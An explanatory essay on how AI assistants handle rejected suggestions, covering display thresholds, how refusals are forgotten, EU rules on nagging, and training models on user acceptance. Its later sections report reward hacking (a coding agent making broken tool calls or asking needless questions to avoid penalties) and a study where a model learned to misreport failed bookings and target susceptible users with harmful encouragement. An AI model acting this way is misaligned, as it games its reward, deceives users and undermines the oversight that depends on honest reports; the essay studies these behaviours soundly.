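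Waiting doesn't always help this much. Chitnis and colleagues trained autocomplete systems that could wait for another letter before suggesting a word. After "th", for example, the next letter may distinguish "this" from "they". The researchers proved that waiting can be better when a wrong suggestion is disruptive enough. But in simulations with real sentences, they found no evidence that these systems let people type faster than a fixed threshold did. A wrong word takes little time to ignore, so avoiding one saves little time.

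Tang and colleagues treat permission separately from costs and benefits. An agent that lacks permission to send emails can't send one, however useful it expects the email to be, but it can ask for permission. If a user has accepted 50 of its drafts in a row, the agent can be confident about the next one, but it still needs the user's agreement before it starts sending emails.

### Grounds for another attempt

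After a rejection, the assistant has a reason to suggest again if one of the numbers in the rule has changed. Rewording the same offer doesn't change any of them unless the user rejected it because of its wording.

New information can make a user more likely to accept a suggestion they rejected. If a user turns down a hired van because their sister is lending them hers, and later mentions that the sister's van has broken down, the assistant can suggest the hired van again and should say why. A request from the user is an even clearer reason to suggest again. De Moor and colleagues trained their filter to treat every manual request as a moment when the developer wanted help, even if the developer then rejected the resulting suggestion.

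A change of task can also change the benefit of a suggestion. The user who dismissed a formal closing on an email to a friend may now be writing to a solicitor. Even if the chance of acceptance were still 21%, a benefit of 5 instead of 3 would lower the threshold to 17%, so the assistant could try once more. Fu and colleagues similarly argue that the stakes change during a task, because missing a chance to help matters more near a deadline and interrupting matters less when the user is visibly stuck.

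A company could also easily use this threshold to justify pestering people. If it adds its own revenue to B, the threshold falls, and the system repeats suggestions more often without being more useful. B and C should measure only what the user gains and loses.

Changing the form of a suggestion can make it less disruptive if the user rejects it again, or avoid the reason for the first rejection. Instead of interrupting, one mode of LookOut put a red check mark on its icon, and the user could hover over the icon to see the suggestion. If the harm to the email user from an unwanted mark like this is 0.25 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 8%, well below the 21% left after a dismissal.

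Offering less can also help. When LookOut couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, PITCH, the planning coach, replaced a five-minute mindfulness break with a few deep breaths. But if the user rejected the help itself, offering a smaller version repeats the rejected suggestion.

Finally, the assistant can ask the user directly, for example, "Would you like me to keep suggesting closings?" In Tang and colleagues' framework, a question's information has value only if the answer could change what the agent does. After one dismissal, there is a 30% chance that the user will say yes. If they do, each later closing is worth 1.4 when they notice it, so asking brings an average gain of about 0.41 per email. If answering places a burden of 2 on the user, twice that of rejecting a closing, the total gain outweighs it after five emails.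 This assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the assistant remembers the answer rather than asking again every week, which would make the question another unwanted suggestion.

### When stopping prevents learning

A system that stops making suggestions can't find out that stopping was a mistake. In the email example, 30% of users still want suggested closings after dismissing one, and they would accept most of the ones they noticed. If the assistant never shows another, its estimate of the chance that a user wants closings stays at 30% for everyone who dismissed one.

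Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. The error can reinforce itself in filters that use a person's history. Jiang and colleagues found that the share of suggestions a developer had accepted in the past week was one of the best predictors of the next response. A developer who accepts few suggestions one week may then get few suggestions and have little chance to improve that record.

The simple display rule contributes to the problem because it counts only the value of the current suggestion. In the email example, a second attempt after one dismissal has an expected value of −0.15. But the user has a 21% chance of accepting it, which would raise the estimated chance of accepting the next one to 51%. The assistant would then resume suggesting closings, each with an expected value of about 1. If the user notices the closings, one later email is enough to make the second attempt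 worthwhile.

The case for trying again weakens quickly with each dismissal. After two dismissals, another attempt is worthwhile only if the user will write at least six more emails, and after three, at least 31. After four, even if the user accepted the next suggestion, the chance of them accepting another would be below 25%. The assistant would therefore stay silent anyway, so a single further attempt would achieve nothing. These figures assume a fixed penalty of 1 for each rejection. If the user finds a repeat straight after a dismissal twice as annoying, a second attempt requires at least five more emails to be worthwhile, instead of one.

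A company can also estimate what would have happened without its filter by showing a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would normally hide. If it shows one in ten of them and records that it did so, each response can count as ten in the estimate. The company can't make this correction if it shows none of them. Tang and colleagues would allow such experiments only where they are ethical and safe, since some participants will get suggestions they have already turned down.

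The least intrusive remedy is to let users ask for the suggestion. LookOut kept its icon on the screen so that people could request help it had failed to offer, and Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals hidden code suggestions. Each use shows that the system was wrong to withhold the suggestion. But people who don't know or remember the shortcut will never correct the mistake.

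## How far and how long a rejection should hold

An assistant that stops making a suggestion has to decide what counts as the same suggestion and when it may try again. Suppose the email user has deleted the formal closing from five messages to friends. The assistant could stop offering that closing, any closing to friends, all closings, or all writing help. The company could even respond by keeping its AI features out of the user's calendar. Any of these restrictions could last for one message, until the user closes the program, or until the user asks for the help again.

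### Narrow and broad readings

Suppose a user deletes a formal closing sentence that the assistant suggested for an email to a friend. If the assistant assumes the user rejected only that sentence, it might end the next email to a friend with "Should you have any queries, kindly let me know", and the user has to delete that too. If it assumes the user rejected all closings, it won't offer one for a later email to a solicitor, even if the user would have liked one.

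The table shows the expected value of each reading over ten emails, eight to friends and two to strangers. It uses the earlier values (3 for an accepted closing, −1 for a rejected one) and acceptance rates (60% where users want closings, 5% where they don't), and assumes that users notice every closing.

| What the assistant stops offering | User dislikes only that sentence | User wants closings only to strangers | User wants no closings |
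|---|---|---|---|
| That sentence | 14 | −3.6 | −8 |
| Closings to friends | 2.8 | 2.8 | −1.6 |
| All closings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the −3.6 is the sum of eight closings to friends, with an average loss of 0.8, and two to strangers, with an average gain of 1.4.

Each reading is best for one of the three users. If the assistant thinks all three users are equally likely, the middle reading, which stops closings to friends, has the highest average value, at 1.3. The narrow reading, which drops only the sentence, averages 0.8, and dropping all closings averages 0. If the assistant then tries a different closing on a friend and the user deletes that too, the value of the narrow reading falls to −2.4, while that of the middle reading falls only to 1.0. The middle reading does well because it stops the suggestions only in the situation where the user rejected them. To use it, the assistant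 must be able to tell friends from strangers, perhaps from the greeting or from past emails.

Reading a rejection more broadly requires different evidence. When a user deletes five suggested closings, the company learns almost nothing about whether they want a warning when they forget an attachment.

Even an explicit refusal can be applied too narrowly. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes trying to silence Workout Buddy, an Apple feature that talks to people through their headphones while they exercise. Selland had apparently agreed to it by clicking through a setup screen, but had to turn it off separately for each type of workout. Switching it off for weightlifting didn't stop it from speaking on the elliptical machine the next day. Separate switches are useful for someone who wants encouragement only while running, but adding one switch for all workouts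 would have let Selland turn the feature off in one step.

### How long a rejection lasts

How long a rejection should hold depends on the user's reason for it. If the user pressed Escape because the phone rang, the reason may be gone within minutes. If they turned down a hired van because their sister is lending them hers, that reason lasts as long as the loan. A dislike of formal closings may last for years.

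A program that discards every rejection when it closes will annoy users who never want a particular suggestion. Someone who opens it on 250 working days a year could have to reject the same suggestion 250 times. But if the program stores rejections permanently, a user who ignored a suggestion only because their phone rang will stop getting that help unless they find the setting that restores it.

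The assistant usually doesn't know why a user rejected a suggestion, but it can see whether the rejections continue. One dismissal might hold only for the current message. If the user dismisses similar suggestions on several days, a passing distraction is a less likely explanation, and the assistant could stop making them for months. An instruction such as "stop adding closings" should hold until the user withdraws it.

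Some systems estimate how long what they learn about a user will remain true. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, November 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches what a person does on their computer and offers help. Coco uses a language model to write short statements about the user and give each one two scores from 1 to 10, one for the strength of the evidence and one for how long the statement is likely to remain true. "The user is on a call" should get a low score for duration, and "the user writes their own closings" a high one. The paper doesn't report how accurate these scores are.

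### How a system loses a refusal

A refusal can drop out of a language model's context, the text it receives with each request. The context has a maximum length, so when a conversation grows too long, the program may cut or summarize the oldest messages, and a brief "no thanks" is easy to lose.

The program may also fail to save the refusal, and a new conversation usually starts with no context except the notes the program kept from earlier ones. Even a saved refusal may later be deleted. One version of Coco keeps at most 50 learned rules and removes the less useful ones when it goes over the limit. A rule for a situation that arises twice a year might be removed because it has few chances to prove useful.

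Finally, a model may have the refusal in its context and still not act on it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found this to be very common in the models of the time. Its benchmark, PrefEval, contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. The researchers chose requests for which an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference, and put unrelated conversation between the preference and the request.

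Each preference came in three forms. In the first, the user stated it outright. In the second, which is the closest to quiet rejection, the user accepted or rejected some of the options the assistant offered. In the third, the user mentioned it in passing during a longer conversation about something else.

After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time, even when the user had stated it outright. The ten turns came to about 3,000 tokens, far fewer than these models could read at once, so the preference was still in the context. Adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences often improved the results greatly. The table shows how often three of the stronger models followed stated preferences when recommending restaurants to travelers.

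| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini nearly always followed the preference when reminded of it, but seldom did so without a reminder. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, which suggests that they could no longer find the preference. Sometimes a model stated the preference correctly and then recommended something that violated it.

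These scores overstate how often the models would have ignored people's wishes in everyday use, because most requests don't conflict with anything the user has said. A language model did the scoring, but it made mistakes in only 5% of the 200 cases the researchers checked.

An assistant can supply the reminder itself by adding its saved note about deleted closings to its context each time it drafts an email to a friend. Stating several preferences in a conversation also made the models more likely to follow them, even when some conflicted. Zhao and colleagues suspect that stating several drew more of the models' attention to preferences in general.

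Newer models are much better at finding things in long conversations. Shao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K3 on questions about past chats. The models answered 90% to 94% of the questions correctly on LongMemEval, where the whole history fitted in the context, but only 38% to 51% on BEAM-1M, which uses much longer histories.

Giving the models Coco's memory instead of the full text raised their BEAM-1M scores to between 68% and 83% but lowered their LongMemEval scores to between 75% and 83%. A memory therefore helps when there is too much to read, but it loses some details from the full text.

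These tests measure whether the model can answer direct questions about the past, whereas PrefEval measures whether it applies a preference that nobody has just mentioned. In another experiment, closer to PrefEval, Shao and colleagues took recordings of computer tasks and had a language model play four users, deciding at each moment whether that user would want help. They then had three small models from 2026 make the same decisions.

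The researchers scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model offers help when the user wants it and stays quiet otherwise. Without any information about the user, the three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Given the exact description that had produced the simulated user's decisions, they still scored only 0.27 to 0.39. With a description like "prefers not to receive frequent notifications", a model still has to judge whether to keep quiet at a given moment. Larger models might do better, but the researchers chose models small enough to run on a person's own computer.

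Apps sometimes forget a rejection for reasons unrelated to the limits of language models. In a July opinion piece, *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, Vargas (2026) complains that apps keep inviting people to use AI features they have already dismissed, and that software that promises to understand us "still can't remember when we've said no". To remember, an app only has to save the date of the dismissal and check it before showing the invitation again. If the invitation returns a week later, the user can't tell whether the app never saved the date, the date was lost when they changed phones, or the company decided that a week was long enough.

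### Letting the user correct the system

The assistant will often misjudge a rejection's scope or duration, so the user needs a way to correct it. Coco has a screen that lists the preferences it has inferred, with examples of the behavior behind each one. The user can keep, edit or reject a preference, and a revised one takes effect only after the user reviews and approves it.

In the email example, such a screen might show "Doesn't want suggested closings" above the five emails. The user would see that all five went to friends and could change the preference to "Doesn't want suggested closings in emails to friends", just as they could edit one of CIPHER's stored phrases.

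Coco needs this kind of check because it learns partly from users not responding. When it predicts that a user could use help, it shows a small pop-up with a brief description and a button labeled "Help me with this". The pop-up disappears after a while, and if the user hasn't clicked the button by then, Coco counts the suggestion as rejected, even if the user was away from the screen.

It then has a model revise its notes on what the user was doing. The instructions are to treat the rejection as correct and remove unsupported claims that the user was struggling, and they include a warning that the revised notes may go into long-term memory. If the user really was stuck but missed the pop-up, Coco may lose a true observation as well as an opportunity to help. This seems inconsistent with another of Coco's prompts, used to find occasions when it should have offered help, which includes the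 instruction "Never infer a preference merely from silence".

That search gives Coco a way to recover from a mistaken rejection. Coco looks through past activity for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation or asking a chatbot to do the work. Once it has at least three such observations, it looks for an earlier moment when it could have predicted the need but stayed quiet. For instance, if a user kept opening ChatGPT to write closings for formal emails, Coco could learn to offer them again.

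With enough feedback, Coco can also narrow the scope of what it has learned. One of the researchers used it for a week. By the second day, it offered help when the word "TODO" appeared in a document and stayed silent when technical output appeared. By the fifth, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the whole document. By the seventh, it offered to write missing text but left the user to add material they had already checked. The example is promising, but it comes from a single user who had helped build the system.

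Ten other people used Coco for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from people learning what Coco was good for. The score counted every pop-up the user didn't click as a mistake, and it could miss occasions when someone wanted help but didn't ask.

Results from the simulated users suggest that Coco is better at learning when to speak than when to stay quiet. The table shows the F1 scores of Qwen-3.5-9B, the model used in the week-long study, before and after it learned rules from feedback.

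| Simulated user | Share of moments when they wanted help | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates whole tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Automates repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Prefers occasional drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Prefers to learn by doing | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the two users who wanted the most help. Before learning, the model offered help at 5% of the moments when users didn't want it, averaged over all four. After learning, it did so at 25%. Shao and colleagues call the increase slight and point out that the original model hardly ever offered help at all. But a user who mostly wants to be left alone would get about five times as many unwanted offers.

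The researchers turned off preference editing during the week-long study to measure what Coco learned by itself. The results therefore don't show whether people would use the editing screen or whether it would improve Coco's suggestions. Several participants did say they wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and have more control over it.

Editing also takes effort, and a user may ignore a request to approve a preference just as they ignored the original suggestion. The email assistant could reduce this problem if it immediately stopped suggesting closings in emails to friends, and asked for approval only before doing the same in emails to strangers.

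A well-chosen question can help establish how far a rejection extends. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) had models question simulated users to find out their unstated preferences. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini's third question, about dietary restrictions, revealed that the user avoided spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B's early questions were about regional dishes and festivals, and this preference didn't come out until its fifth.

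The four models in the study, all now old, succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time, depending on the task. They generally did worse when the user had more preferences to discover. An email assistant should start with a general question, such as "Do you want me to suggest closings at all?", before asking about particular wordings, because few real users would answer five questions about how to end an email.

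### What EU law requires

Companies sometimes have a reason to keep asking after a refusal, because some people eventually give in. Nagging means repeatedly interrupting people with a request they have already turned down or put off. It is a dark pattern, an interface design that pushes people toward choices they might not otherwise make.

The European Union has several rules on repeated requests, but they mostly deal with explicit choices and with permission to use personal data. Its Digital Services Act bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate people. Under Article 25(3), the European Commission "may issue guidelines" on how this ban applies to particular practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made, but the article sets no waiting period. The ban excludes practices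 that the EU's laws on data protection or unfair commercial practices already cover, as the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* shows.

The European Commission has also announced a Digital Fairness Act, intended to strengthen consumer protection online. In a November 2025 report, it scheduled the proposal for 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to approve the proposal before it became law.

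A more specific rule may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). If a visitor refuses cookies, the website would have to wait four months before asking again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Visitors would also be able to refuse with a single click (Usercentrics, *What to Know About the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus Package*).

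PPC Land reported that an earlier draft had a six-month wait. By then, the member states had already removed a plan for a browser signal that would have let people make one lasting choice for many websites. Without that signal, each website can ask separately. Someone who regularly visits 50 sites and refuses cookies on all of them could get up to 150 repeat requests a year with a four-month wait, or 100 with a six-month wait.

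None of this is law yet. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and any line of the text could change before the two sides agree.

The Digital Markets Act already sets a waiting period for repeated consent requests, but only for gatekeepers, the very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated. Gatekeepers need a user's consent to combine personal data from different services, among other things. If the user refuses or withdraws consent, the gatekeeper may not repeat its request for the same purpose "more than once within a period of one year", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*.

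Draft guidance from October 2025 explains how this would work in practice. Under the EDPB and European Commission's *Guidelines on the interplay between the DMA and the GDPR* (2025), a company can't get around the limit by rewording its request. If the user is signed in, it can save the refusal in their account and respect it on all their devices. If they aren't, it should save only a generic marker on the device, without a unique identifier. It may ask again if the user deletes the marker or switches to another device, so protecting the user's privacy can mean forgetting their refusal. (Consultation on the draft ran until 4 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*.)

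Under the draft, the one-year limit starts only when the user actively grants or refuses consent. If the user closes or abandons the request, the company can't use their data, but it may ask again until they choose. The company must still follow consumer law, which can mean letting people put off the decision and not putting undue pressure on them.

None of these rules sets a waiting period after a quiet rejection. Their waiting periods apply only to requests for consent, not to ordinary suggestions such as an email closing or an invitation to try an AI feature. An app that offers only "Turn on" and "Not now" gives the user no way to refuse.

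Closing a suggestion window once may not be a refusal, but closing it repeatedly is stronger evidence of one. In the email example, the probability that the user wants the suggestion is 30% after one dismissal, 15% after two and 7% after three, provided that each dismissal is independent evidence. A system could allow for the user being distracted once or twice and treat the third dismissal as a refusal.

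## Training models on acceptance and rejection

A filter holds back a model's unwanted suggestions, while training can change the model so that it makes fewer of them. In 2025, Cursor's developers used training for this purpose in the code editor's Tab feature, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key.

Jackson and colleagues considered a separate filter like Copilot's, but they wanted to use the Tab model's extensive knowledge of code. However, a company can put a filter like the personalized one that Jiang and colleagues built in front of any model. It can also adjust the filter by changing a single number, whereas changing a trained model's threshold takes more training.

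### A reward that contains a threshold

In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns an average of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If a model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion and −0.25 when the user rejects it, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance yields 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance yields −0.15, so a model that maximizes its reward will show the first and hold back the second. The sizes of the two rewards are the values from the display rule (B = 3 and C = 1) divided by four. For any other threshold t, the rewards are 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection.

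The score of zero for showing nothing matters as much to the threshold as the other two numbers. If showing nothing scored −0.1 instead, a suggestion would be the better choice whenever p − 0.25 was above −0.1, so the threshold would fall to 15%.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model's choices are partly random, so in similar situations it sometimes makes a suggestion and sometimes doesn't. Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction given by the average of

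R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the situation, a is what the model did, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to doing that, and R is the reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise the log probability fastest.

Suppose an email assistant offers a closing in 600 of 1,000 messages to friends, and users accept 60 of the closings. The acceptances add 45 to the total reward and the 540 rejections subtract 135. The result is −90, so training makes the assistant less likely to offer closings to friends.

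The formula is correct only for data collected from the current model. After the update, the assistant might offer closings in 400 of every 1,000 such messages and word some of them differently. The old log would still contain 600 responses to the old closings and none to the new wording. Developers can reweight the old responses to correct for the change in frequency, but they can't learn from them how users would respond to the new wording.

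Cursor therefore releases new versions of the model throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab averages more than 400 million requests a day, so it handles at least 25 million in that time.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If Tab had as many opportunities to make suggestions, programmers would have accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing a fifth fewer. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they made the comparison or whether the accepted suggestions were as long as before. The reward they actually use takes length into account, which should limit the tendency toward short, safe suggestions that comes from choosing suggestions by acceptance alone.

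The simplified reward treats all rejections the same. The penalty is 0.25 whether the programmer read and dismissed the suggestion or never noticed it.

### Training an agent on its users' replies

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers, so Cursor uses the responses of real users instead. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, and releases the new version if tests show no serious decline.

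In Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewarded, so improvements in them are better evidence that the training worked as designed than that it helped users.

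The training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by deliberately making a broken call on a task it would probably fail. For example, if success earned 1, failure earned −1 and the chance of success was 20%, trying would earn −0.6 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

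The second case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept encouraging Composer to ask instead of edit, and its rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, but doesn't say how.

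In both cases, the model got more reward for avoiding the task than for attempting it. A reward of zero for doing nothing is right for Tab because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. But Composer's users have asked for work, so they lose something when it avoids the task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because people trying to get something done will object. That holds only if users can see what went wrong and their objections affect the reward. A user who gets a reasonable-sounding question can't tell that the agent asked it in order to avoid a penalty.

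*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system that learned from senior software engineers' conversations with a coding assistant. To turn the engineers' replies into rewards, a judge labels each reply as positive or negative and records separately whether the user's verdict was fair. If the assistant follows an instruction correctly and the user still objects, the judge labels the reply "negative" and "unreasonable". When a user rephrases a request, the system treats this as an implicit rejection, a sign that the assistant misunderstood.

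Keeping the two labels separate lets a developer avoid penalizing a model for a user's mistake. But a rejection can be a mistake only where there is a right answer. A user who deletes a good closing because they don't like it has made no mistake, and a judge that marked the deletion as unreasonable would be overruling their taste.

### Using a grader instead

GitHub also trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, for a Copilot feature it launched in February 2025, but the model's rewards don't come from users. An early version, trained on finished code changes from inside the company, was too cautious and often did nothing. Finished changes omit the abandoned and half-finished edits programmers make along the way, so GitHub recorded volunteers' editing sessions and fine-tuned a model on those.

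Fine-tuning on good examples couldn't explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad. GitHub therefore added reinforcement learning with a grader, a large reasoning model that scores each suggestion against written criteria. The criteria cover whether the edit is correct and whether the proposed change is easy for the programmer to read. GitHub regularly checks the model's output for new signs of an unhelpful edit and adds them to the criteria.

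The table compares three releases in 2025 with the version in use at the time. The last column is the product of the first two rates, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accepted.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
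| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

After complaints about too many suggestions, GitHub made the model offer fewer in the May release. By this estimate, programmers still accepted as many as before. The November release showed about a quarter fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted slightly fewer. The grader's contribution is unclear because GitHub also changed the training data, prompts and thresholds.

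A grader can score suggestions that no user has seen. Its scores also aren't skewed when programmers ignore a suggestion because they are busy or accept one because they are tired of refusing. However, the scores don't show whether a particular programmer wanted the edit. Some GitHub users asked for fewer suggestions and others for more, and GitHub says it is exploring a model that adapts to what each person accepts, dismisses and ignores.

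One way to combine the two is to train on a population first and then adapt to the individual. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained a proactive assistant on a week of simulated daily life for each of 1,000 invented people. The assistant then used simple feedback from its user to adjust its internal calculations on the user's device, without changing its parameters. In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalized replies more often and reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. However, they were responding to scenarios, where an assistant is easier to tolerate than when it interrupts real work.

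### Teaching a recommender what to leave out

Recommender systems faced the same problem earlier. They typically select candidates by predicting what a user will like, and leave dislikes to a later ranking stage. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Google instead taught the selection stage what not to recommend, working on a short-form content platform with billions of users.

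Their recommender summarizes a user's history as a list of numbers, s, and gives each item y a list of its own, v. It turns these into a probability of recommending the item:

p(y | s) = exp(s · v_y) ÷ the sum of exp(s · v) over all items

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is higher when the predictions are worse. For an item the user liked, the loss is −log p. The "not-to-recommend" loss for an item the user rejected is −log(1 − p), which is near zero when the recommender would hardly ever choose it. The total is

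L = −Σ r log p(y | s) − Σ w log(1 − p(y | s))

The first sum covers the liked items and the second covers the rejected ones. The weights r and w let the developer count an explicit dislike more heavily than a skip. With w = 1, a rejected item adds 0.22 to the loss if its probability is 0.2, but only 0.02 if its probability is 0.02.

If the ordinary loss gave rejected items a negative weight, a few dislikes could destabilize training in a catalog of millions of items, where most probabilities are tiny. Each rejected item would add the term w log p, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. The term's slope with respect to p is 1,000w at a probability of 0.001 and keeps growing as the item becomes less likely. The slope of the not-to-recommend loss stays close to w at these low probabilities.

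Wang and colleagues tested the method on live users. On the homepage, using dislikes as both inputs and training labels cut the dislike rate by 2.44%. Using them only as inputs cut it by 0.34%, which could have been chance. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.60%. The number of people who dismissed items fell by 2.05%, although the training hadn't used dismissals.

A separate experiment used skips as negative labels in a full-screen feed. A measure of enjoyment rose by 0.40%, and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%, which is good for the platform but not necessarily for its users.

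These figures don't show how strongly the recommender reacts to a single dislike, since people who dislike an item may also behave differently in other ways. To isolate the reaction, Wang and colleagues simulated users who each consumed 49 items at random. At the 50th, they split each history in two. In one branch the user watched for a long time, and in the other they did the same and also pressed "dislike". The measure of responsiveness is

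(similar items after a dislike − similar items without one) ÷ similar items without one

where "similar" means the share of the next recommendations from the same creator or on the same kind of subject. If that share is 10% without a dislike and 4% with one, the result is −60%.

Across 2,000 simulations, a model that ignored dislikes did not change its recommendations in response to them. When the model used dislikes only as inputs, recommendations of similar content fell by 22.7%. When it also used them as training labels, those recommendations fell by 60.8%, and recommendations from the same creator fell by 64.1%. The test covers only one step ahead, so a recommender could score well and still bring the same creator back an hour later.

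### When persistence pays

All these methods treat an acceptance as a success, however it came about. If people sometimes give in after repeated requests, training on acceptance can teach a model to keep asking.

Suppose an assistant wants to take over a user's calendar, and repeated requests wear the user down. The chance that they agree is 10% the first time, 20% the second, 40% the third and 80% the fourth. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a model that considered only the current request would never start, because 10% is below the threshold. A model that planned ahead would start, because it would expect to lose 0.15 on the first request and 0.05 on the second, then gain 0.15 on the third and 0.55 on the fourth. After allowing for users who agree early, the average total reward is 0.15 per user. By the fourth request, 91% of users have agreed.

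The simplified reward at least penalizes rejections, and three of them exactly offset one acceptance. A cruder reward of 1 if the user ever agreed and 0 otherwise would favor asking again after every rejection. Even a user with a 10% chance of agreeing to each request would agree within five requests 41% of the time.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies a similar incentive. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content matches them. A recommender that maximizes engagement over a long period can therefore increase it by shifting users toward those preferences. The usual engagement metrics won't reveal the shift, because they measure how well each choice matches what the user wants at the time.

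The researchers propose estimating such shifts before releasing a recommender. They train a model on records of what past recommenders displayed and what users chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history, then uses that estimate to predict their choice from the next list. To test a new recommender, the researchers simulate a choice from its list, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

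They then need a standard for which changes are acceptable. They use two "safe" reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. The distance between a recommender's effect and a reference point is the sum, over time, of

value of the chosen item to the user now − its value under the reference preferences

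For example, an item worth 3 to the user now but only 1 under their initial preferences adds 2 to the distance. The penalized recommender maximizes engagement as judged by the user's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, measured by each standard. The short-term recommenders considered only the next choice, while the long-term ones planned ahead.

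| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-term | Long-term | Short-term, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by users' final preferences and worst when judged by their initial ones. Penalizing it reversed this but lowered engagement by about 30%. When the researchers trained the penalized version on their learned model of users instead of the simulated users themselves, the total of the three scores was only slightly lower (15.5, compared with 16.1).

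This shows that the incentive can have such an effect, but not how often it does. The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and easier to engage. They also acknowledge that their reference points are crude. A person who used to write their own email closings and now accepts the assistant's may have given up, or may have come to like them. If initial preferences are the reference point, both changes would count as shifts to avoid.

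### Learning which users give in

A language model can learn to influence people without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in conversations only one or two turns long. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then collected new ratings for the updated model.

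In one task, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of going. In another task, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to provide it.

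The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to identify these susceptible users from descriptions of their character, and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It did not differ from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

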